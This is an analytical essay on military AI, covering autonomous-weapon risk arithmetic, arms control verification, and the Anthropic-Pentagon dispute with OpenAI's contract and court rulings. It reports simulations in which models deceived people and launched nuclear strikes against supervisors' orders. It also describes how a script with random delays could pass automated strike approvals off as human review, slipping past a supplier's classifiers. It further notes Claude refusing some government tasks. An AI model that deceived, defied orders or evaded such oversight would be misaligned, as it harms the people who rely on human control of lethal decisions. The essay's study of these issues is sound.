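The evidence that robots spare soldiers is weak support for autonomous weapons, because remotely controlled robots can keep soldiers out of danger too. President Zelenskyy said in 2026 that Ukrainian ground robots and drones had taken a Russian position without infantry or Ukrainian casualties, and that the Russians there had surrendered. The Decoder points out that people remotely controlled the ground robots in a comparable operation in December 2024. A person watching through a camera may also be better than an autonomous weapon at recognising a surrender.

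### How small an increase in nuclear risk would matter

Aguirre's calculation about nuclear war is an answer to the promise of saved lives. In it, machines save *N* soldiers but raise the probability of a nuclear war that would kill *M* people from *p* to *q*. The additional deaths they cause are

*qM* − (*N* + *pM*) = (*q* − *p*)*M* − *N*,

so they cost more lives than they save when (*q* − *p*)*M* is greater than *N*. Aguirre's 2020 essay gives the difference as (*q* − *p*)(*M* − *N*), which doesn't follow from his premises. If the machines left the nuclear risk unchanged, his expression would be zero, although they would have saved *N* soldiers. It also has no threshold, since any increase in risk at all would count against the machines.

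With 50,000 soldiers saved and one billion nuclear deaths, the correct threshold is 0.005 percentage points, which is so low that his conclusion hardly changes. Arkin is more concerned with civilians than with soldiers, but if the machines also saved 200,000 civilians, the threshold would rise only to 0.025 points.

A commenter on the essay preferred to count over a longer period. About 87,000 people a year were dying in conflicts involving states. If automation cut this by a quarter for thirty years, it would save about 650,000 lives. Autonomous weapons would cancel that benefit if they raised the chance of nuclear war over those thirty years by 0.065 percentage points, for example from 5 to 5.065 per cent.

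No forecaster could detect a change that small. If the machines instead lowered the risk by 0.065 points, they would save another 650,000 lives. So it matters a great deal whether *q* is higher than *p*.

People have sometimes stopped an escalation that a machine might have continued. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight on clouds. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* uses the case to ask whether military AI can leave room for such disobedience. The paper also warns that if a country's AI causes an accident that looks like an attack, the country may be unable to explain what went wrong or promise that it won't happen again.

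Clashes that destroy only machines may be easier to settle. Bogosian argues that money can compensate a government for a wrecked machine in a way that it can't for dead soldiers. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He might well have gone ahead if the aircraft had carried a crew.

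Both effects could be real. The risk of nuclear war in a decade is roughly the number of armed clashes between nuclear powers multiplied by the chance that any one of them leads to nuclear war. Ten clashes with a chance of one in 1,000 each make a risk of about 1 per cent. If machines double the number of clashes but make each one 60 per cent less dangerous, the risk falls to 0.8 per cent. It rises to 1.2 per cent if they make each one only 40 per cent less dangerous, and nobody knows which reduction is closer to the truth.

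Still, the calculation is a serious problem for Arkin's proposal. He wants to use autonomous weapons in intense wars between states, where fewer civilians are among the fighters, but those wars are also the most likely to become nuclear. An engineer who takes both arguments seriously has good reason to avoid working on weapons that could attack a nuclear power's forces, such as drones that hunt submarines, and much less reason to avoid working on a gun that protects a ship or a village from missiles.

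### Rivals who build them anyway

Companies tend to rely on a different argument, which would apply even if autonomous weapons saved no lives. Palantir, which sells data software to the British, American and allied armed forces, made a fairly thoughtful version of it in its *Submission to the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee* (2023). It argued that these forces need effective tools to deter enemies of similar strength and win modern wars, and thought a race to adopt such technology was probably already emerging. It also said that its commitment to the law of war ruled out a "blank check" for technology, and that this made it even more important to succeed "on our own principled terms".

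Palantir has an obvious commercial interest in this argument, but the company didn't use it to promote autonomous weapons in general. It doubted that anyone could build a general-purpose one that society would accept. It thought a narrow one might be possible, such as a weapon that attacks tanks in certain weather and on certain terrain, but that even this might prove unfit for use after years of development. It compared the problem with self-driving cars, which it said were still not fully autonomous in 2023, despite promises going back to 2015. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, but only in areas their operators have prepared for, which is close to the narrow use Palantir had in mind.

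Palantir was more enthusiastic about software that helps officers choose targets, which it claimed can give people more time to think and still shorten the whole process. If a program cuts a search through satellite images from three hours to five minutes, an officer could spend half an hour on the decision and still finish much sooner. But an army can use the saved time to attack more targets instead, as the Israeli army reportedly did with Lavender.

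The Zaporizhzhia strike supports the claim that rivals will build autonomous weapons. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the drone ran on an Nvidia minicomputer that isn't on sale in Russia but is available through resale markets. The minicomputer costs as little as $249, and its usual buyers include students. Western engineers can't do much to prevent such use by refusing to build weapons. Bogosian adds that campaigns against autonomous weapons mostly influence people in democracies, so they may weaken democracies without restraining Russia or China.

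A democracy doesn't necessarily need the same weapon as its rival. The best defence against a drone that picks out propane tanks may be a gun that shoots down drones, which few campaigners would object to. The United States has destroyed its declared stock of chemical weapons, although it believes some other countries still have them. Whether democracies need autonomous weapons depends on what those weapons can do that remote-controlled ones and better defences can't. The case for them is probably strongest on a front where jamming cuts every radio link.

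An arms race can also leave both sides worse off. In the table, two countries each decide whether to build autonomous weapons. Country A's result comes first, and higher numbers are better.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by building whether B holds back (4 rather than 3) or builds (2 rather than 1). The same is true for B, so both build and get 2, although both would get 3 if they both held back. People who argue from rivalry are right that a country does worse by holding back alone. But by the same reasoning, both countries would gain from an agreement to hold back that each could check. If building alone were worth only 2.5, say because the weapons were hard to control, each country would choose to hold back as long as it was confident that the other would too.

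Holding back is harder during a war. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will completely displace human targeting. Commanders may decide that it is irresponsible to keep a person in a job that a machine does faster. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that each country may then have an interest in its *enemy* keeping people in control. A country could prefer enemy officers to a machine that pursues military goals without compassion, even if it doesn't trust those officers.

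The claim that democracies need *careful* people to build their weapons needs evidence that less careful engineers would otherwise take the jobs, and that commanders would let careful ones act on their caution. Bogosian expects machines that kill to face stricter safety and ethics requirements than any others, and thinks civilian AI could benefit from the resulting standards. That could happen in a peacetime programme with years of testing and review by senior officials. The drone over Zaporizhzhia, with its cheap computer and unencrypted software, suggests that standards in a long war can be very different.

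### Research on verification and testing

A researcher can also take part by making limits on military AI easier to enforce. This is the main proposal of *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, by Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. Their model is nuclear arms control. A 1987 treaty required the Soviet Union to give up its SS-20 missiles but let it keep the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two had different arrangements of warheads, so experts developed a neutron detector that could tell them apart.

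Inspectors have no equivalent of a neutron detector for AI, so they can't measure whether a model will recommend a first strike. Fujimoto and Benz don't think that methods for interpreting a model's internal workings are good enough yet to convince experts on both sides. They cite simulations by Xu and colleagues (2025) in which 12 models took catastrophic actions and deceived people without being told to. In these simulations, some models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning didn't remove the danger.

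Fujimoto and Benz conclude that nobody could realistically enforce an arms control agreement if armies deployed such models today. This conclusion is too strong, since inspectors could still count launchers or check that a drone has no warhead. It is more plausible when applied to an agreement about how a model will behave.

Their first proposal is to work out what countries could let one another inspect without giving away military secrets. This might include a model's code, training data, logs and weights (the numbers set by training). Two countries might, for example, agree on a set of tests and run them inside a sealed facility that releases only the results. Inspectors could keep a digital fingerprint of the software that passed and use it to check later that a drone carried the same version, without reading its code. The army would have to bring every update back for testing, and the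 drone would need hardware that revealed any attempt to swap the software. An enemy's inspectors would have to trust every part of this system, and engineers know how to build only some of it.

The second proposal is for researchers to test whether limits on computing power would reduce the risks of military AI. Fujimoto and Benz suspect that computing power is more closely linked to danger in military systems than in AI generally. They may be right about models that plan campaigns, but the link looks doubtful for small drones, because the computer that helped to kill three people in Zaporizhzhia costs less than many phones.

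They also want research on how hostile countries' AI systems could cooperate, including simulated negotiations, and suggest that AI models might eventually join the networks of experts who manage arms control. But there is evidence that models deceive people in simulated crises, so negotiators would need much better tests before they relied on a model.

Their last proposal is to measure whether people are losing control of military decisions. An army could record how often officers overrule a program, how long they spend on each case and how well they perform without it. If officers overruled 8 per cent of the program's recommendations one year and 1 per cent three years later, the program might have improved or the officers might have stopped checking. The army could add recommendations with known errors to the queue, which would help to show which explanation is right.

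The objections to arms control apply to all of this work. Inspections can expose weaknesses to an enemy, and the Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. Fujimoto and Benz accept that it may be too early for binding limits on military AI. In the meantime, governments could exchange information about their research, as they did to build confidence during the Cold War. Researchers who develop verification methods now can't make governments use them, but without such methods there will be no way to check whether countries are keeping an agreement.

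None of this work requires anyone to build a weapon. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in 1944, before it had produced a bomb, and later helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed how to control nuclear arms. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. An AI researcher could likewise refuse to work on autonomous weapons and spend her career learning to inspect them, though she would probably need a military's permission to examine one.

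## Taking part within limits: Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

For about two years, Anthropic supplied AI to the American armed forces on condition that they didn't use it in fully autonomous weapons. Claude could help officers plan an attack, as long as a person decided whom to attack. The Pentagon eventually rejected the restriction on autonomous weapons, and the resulting dispute is the fullest test so far of whether a developer can supply a military while keeping its AI from deciding whom to kill.

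### The contracts of 2025

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had access to a version called Claude Gov through other companies' platforms. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the arrangement, using mostly undisputed facts. The Pentagon had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it top-secret clearance.

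In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The Intercept, an American news site, sued for the paperwork and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". All four contracts also provided for sharing information in both directions. The planned uses ranged from logistics to "warfighting" and automated decisions, so Anthropic knew from the start that it was helping a military to fight.

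Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic also banned "lethal" or "kinetic" uses, while RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) lists weapons development among the permitted uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions during the negotiations, so the two reports may describe different stages.

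Anthropic had very little power to enforce the policy. In the commercial version of Claude, automated safeguards can detect harmful use and sometimes stop it. In Claude Gov, they only recorded a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores or the prompts. Once the Pentagon had a model, Anthropic couldn't alter it or shut it down. Anthropic could train Claude beforehand to refuse some tasks, but after that it had to rely on the Pentagon's promise to follow the policy.

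### "Any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, issued a memo requiring every Pentagon contract for AI services to permit any lawful use.

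Under this phrase, a lawful use could include running an autonomous weapon, because Directive 3000.09 allows those that pass its reviews. The law on surveillance also has gaps. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. He thought powerful AI could assemble these records into a picture of any person's life.

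Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, excluding it from Pentagon work, or possibly invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei replied publicly that the threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential.

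### Why Amodei refused

Amodei wrote on 26 February that partially autonomous weapons, such as those in Ukraine, were vital to the defence of democracy, and that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. But he said current frontier models were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, and that he would not knowingly supply a product that put soldiers and civilians at risk. He also said that without proper oversight such weapons couldn't match the judgment of trained troops. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

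He thought mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values, and a more reliable model would only make it more effective. But with autonomous weapons, he was asking the Pentagon to wait. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* mentions that Anthropic reportedly even pitched for the drone-swarm contest that Google withdrew from.

The claim about reliability is plausible. Transformer compares these weapons with Waymo's driverless taxis, which drove millions of miles under human oversight before the company trusted them. Nobody has done the equivalent for a general-purpose model in battle. A developer also tends to know its models' faults better than its customers do. In an email of 15 January, Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from understanding how "these particular models behave", and that he was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in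 running operations.

The Pentagon could reply that it has its own experts and that its directive already requires realistic testing. If Claude is too unreliable for a weapon, those tests ought to show it. Amodei's statement also gave no error rate at which he would drop the objection, so the Pentagon could not know how long it would have to wait. Anthropic's best answer is probably that senior officials can waive the directive's reviews when the military need is urgent, which is when they are most likely to want to use a weapon that isn't ready.

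### Why the Pentagon wouldn't accept a veto

Lin's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* of March 2026 summarised the Pentagon's view that it, not a private company, must decide which functions are safe for its AI tools. The objection is that nobody elected the supplier, which is also the objection to models that refuse orders.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that in a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told officials that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross a red line. Suppose Claude is coordinating a base's guns when 60 drones attack at three in the morning, too many for the crew to approve each shot. If an officer has to reach somebody at Anthropic first, the drones may arrive before the officer gets an answer. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any role in operations beyond its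 usage policy. But if Michael's account is right, the Pentagon had good reason to find the arrangement unworkable.

Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to Trump, makes a broader version of the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He says that the armed forces face operational uncertainty when the supplier of an essential AI system reserves control over lawful uses of it. That is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but the Pentagon could have done so without punishing Anthropic, since Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

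### The break of 27 February

At 3:47 p.m., before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and similar agencies to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote that Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

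Hegseth formally designated the company on 3 March under two different procurement laws, so two courts later ruled on the dispute. But the negotiations hadn't quite ended. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here."

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: the Pentagon may not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI said it opposed the designation of Anthropic and had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms. It also claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than Anthropic's.

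The table compares Anthropic's terms, as Lin describes them, with the contract language that OpenAI published.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | All lawful uses except two | "All lawful purposes", within existing law and safety protocols |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The model may not "independently direct" them where law or policy requires human control |
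| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data |
| Other high-stakes decisions | No separate limit | The model may not make those that existing rules reserve for a person |
| Where the model runs | On Pentagon and contractor systems | Only in the cloud |
| Filters | Anthropic can train in refusals but can't intervene later | OpenAI runs the filters and can update them |
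| What the company can see | No prompts | Enough, according to OpenAI, to verify its red lines |

OpenAI got surveillance wording close to what Amodei had wanted, though most of it was added on 2 March, after the first announcement. The new language covers personal data that the government buys, which was Amodei's main example. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. But the language prohibits only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance, which leaves some room for argument about what is prohibited.

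OpenAI's contract restricts autonomous weapons much less than its red line does. The red line rules out using its models to direct them at all, but the contract's clause rules this out only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause therefore prohibits only what other rules already prohibit, although it lets OpenAI end the contract if the Pentagon breaks those rules. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve every strike, so an autonomous weapon could pass the directive's reviews and fall outside the clause.

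OpenAI says that later changes to the law or to Pentagon policy won't weaken these limits, because the contract refers to the rules as they are today. The published text supports this for testing, where it cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, but the clause on human control mentions only "Department policy", without a date. That could matter because Trump has since ordered the Pentagon to update the directive.

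In an internal memo obtained by the press, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI was a rival and had just signed with the customer Anthropic had lost. But the contract's language on weapons, taken alone, gives his criticism considerable support, so OpenAI's red line depends mostly on its technical safeguards.

### Planning strikes from the cloud

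OpenAI's main technical safeguard is to run its models only in data centres, never on "edge" devices such as a drone's own computer. Its argument goes roughly like this:

1. A fully autonomous weapon has to keep working when its connection fails.
2. So the model that controls it has to run on the weapon.
3. The contract allows OpenAI's models to run only in the cloud.
4. So they cannot power a fully autonomous weapon.

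Suppose a model in a data centre is analysing surveillance video of a valley. It picks out a truck, chooses a drone 30 kilometres away, and sends the drone a location, a picture of the truck and permission to attack. At 30 metres a second, the drone will take nearly 17 minutes to arrive. If the enemy jams its radio one second after the message gets through, the drone can still fly on and use a simple onboard program to match the truck to the picture. The model in the data centre made the kill decision without human approval, even though OpenAI's software was never on the drone.

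Premise 2 is therefore false. A weapon has to carry its own model only if it must choose *new* targets after losing its connection. Cloud-only deployment would keep OpenAI's models out of such a weapon, which is a useful limit, but it wouldn't stop a system that chooses the target before the connection fails. The CCW experts' definition would probably cover the data centre and the drone together, as a combination of components.

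Anthropic had considered and rejected a cloud-only limit, according to Transformer's summary of an Atlantic report. The report describes the distinction between cloud and edge as "less a wall and more of a gradient", because battlefield networks can connect drones to distant data centres. Armies also want to keep those connections working, since the most capable models are in the cloud.

The kill decision in the valley is under human control only if a person makes it, so OpenAI would need to know whether someone really approved the attack. OpenAI is better placed to check than Anthropic was, because it runs the service and can apply classifiers, which are programs that sort requests or answers by type. A classifier might well detect a request for the model to choose a target. But a source quoted by Transformer told The Verge that classifiers couldn't confirm that a human had reviewed the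 decision before the strike.

The timing of approvals could help OpenAI tell whether a person is giving them. If 60 approvals each arrive a fifth of a second after the model proposes a target, a script is almost certainly sending them. But a programmer could make the script wait for a random time between 20 and 40 seconds, and the approvals would then look like those of a hurried officer. If the Pentagon records approvals in its own software, OpenAI may see nothing after the model's answer.

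It is also unclear whether OpenAI could stop a use that it did detect. The company says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety filters, while The Verge's source said the filters may not block anything the government considers legal. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told staff that they "do not get to make operational decisions". OpenAI also says that engineers and safety researchers with security clearances will be "in the loop". They may have more information than a classifier does, but they would have to keep classified details secret.

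The cloud-only rule covers only the models that OpenAI supplies under this contract. It doesn't apply to the company's open models, like those in the drone-swarm trial that Shoker discussed, because anyone can run them on their own hardware. In a statement of principles on 8 July that Broadband Breakfast describes, OpenAI repeated the red line against directing autonomous weapons and said it supported legislation on the highest-risk military uses. Unlike a cloud contract, a law could also cover the open models.

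### The August ruling in California

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The main claim was that the government had punished the company for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the punishment would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. The government then had to show that it would have done the same thing anyway.

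Lin relied heavily on statements by government officials. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael, in his memo justifying the designation, complained about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic's limits had been in force for two years without anyone calling the company a risk. The designation came after Amodei had publicly refused the Pentagon's terms, while private talks were still going well. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of the company.

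Michael's memo had also warned that Anthropic might disable or change Claude in the middle of a war. Anthropic showed that it couldn't access a model once the Pentagon had it, and that to update Claude it had to supply a new model, which the Pentagon would test first. The government then backed away from the claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. In Lin's view, this left only the complaint that officials no longer trusted Anthropic.

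The law behind this designation defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin held that Anthropic didn't fit that definition. She also found that the government should have let the company respond before designating it. Her ruling protects a company from punishment for defending its limits in public, but it doesn't oblige the Pentagon to accept those limits, and she stressed that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers.

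### The September ruling in Washington

Anthropic challenged the second designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, before a federal appeals court in Washington. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Amodei had made much the same point, but he thought Claude was too unpredictable to trust with a weapon, while the judges thought it might fail to do what the Pentagon wanted.

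Katsas and Rao upheld the designation on 25 September, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law in this case covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise manipulate" it. Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse tasks. He accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but ruled that its motives were irrelevant. Both rulings could be correct, because the California case involved a different law, about adversaries.

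The majority also thought the risk was real. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Katsas worried a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage" because Anthropic had enforced its contract through training. The court pointed out that Claude had already refused some government users' tasks. In 2025, for example, the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic then worked with the government to fix the problem.

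The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could change Claude Gov after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court still thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The Pentagon's tests don't fully answer this worry. If a new version refuses one in 1,000 orders of some kind and testers try 500, they have about a 61 per cent chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of seeing no refusals.

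But the same is true of every company's models. OpenAI arguably has more continuing control over the Pentagon's use of its models than Anthropic had, because it can update its filters while the Pentagon is using the service. By Katsas's reasoning, OpenAI manipulates its product too. The Pentagon could answer that OpenAI agreed to allow all lawful uses, so its filters shouldn't block lawful work. In that case, the risk depends less on whether a supplier is technically able to interfere than on what it has promised about interfering.

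The majority also rejected Anthropic's First Amendment claim, holding that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy. Lin had considered that explanation but found that the contract dispute alone would not have led to the punishment. On due process, the majority found that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic of the decision and given it a chance to respond.

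Henderson argued that Congress passed the law to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage. She did not think it applied to an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". This is a strong objection, because almost every software supplier decides what its product will and won't do. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words suggested a narrower purpose.

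### After the ruling

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, by the same three judges or the full court. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions important enough for the full court. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably hear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

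Anthropic says its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business. Even so, it raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A smaller company that relied more on defence income might not have survived the same dispute.

The next day, Michael said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his complaint that Anthropic's terms prohibit "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development". His complaint is hard to reconcile with Lin's finding that Anthropic had kept only two restrictions, or with Amodei's statement that the Pentagon already used Claude for operational planning.

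### Claude in Venezuela and Iran

The best-documented dispute about a particular operation concerns the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Michael said that an Anthropic executive, talking to a company that supplied software to the Pentagon, had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. According to RedState, Anthropic gave the court press reports that identified the operation as Maduro's capture. It isn't publicly known whether the executive was worried about the law, the ethics or Claude's ability to do the job. Michael didn't describe any attempt to stop Claude's use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection. Claude's role in the operation isn't public either.

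The evidence about the war with Iran is thinner. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the military said humans made the final decisions. According to Freedom Bunker, CNBC reported that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations there after the talks collapsed. Other press reports say the Pentagon used Claude through Maven.

Most other claims are speculation, because nobody has published records showing which targets, if any, Claude proposed, how long officers spent checking them, or whether its mistakes led to a particular strike. If officers approved every target, this use of Claude didn't break Anthropic's ban, because software that proposes targets isn't an autonomous weapon. In that case, Claude could have helped to kill many people without crossing either of the company's red lines.

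The Pentagon took months to replace Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that the move was still under way, although the Pentagon's 180-day deadline had just passed. By November, Michael said, the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities". But the government did not cut off Anthropic completely. Lin cites press reports that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, started using the company's Mythos model, which is especially good at finding security flaws in software.

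### Whether the limits held, and who could check

Anthropic kept its two limits to the end of the negotiations, and no public evidence shows that the Pentagon broke them while it was using Claude. But Anthropic couldn't have detected a violation, since it saw neither the prompts nor the risk scores. When one of its executives asked about an operation, the Pentagon cited the question as a reason to distrust the company. Anthropic's limits keep Claude out of autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon has moved its war work to other suppliers, and the limits don't restrict the models that replaced Claude.

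There is also no public evidence that the Pentagon has crossed OpenAI's red lines. OpenAI can see more than Anthropic could, but it probably can't tell whether an officer considered a target or a script approved it. Its contract may also permit some of the uses that its red line rules out. Pentagon officials and OpenAI staff with security clearances are best placed to check. Everyone else has to rely on what they choose to disclose or what lawsuits can uncover.
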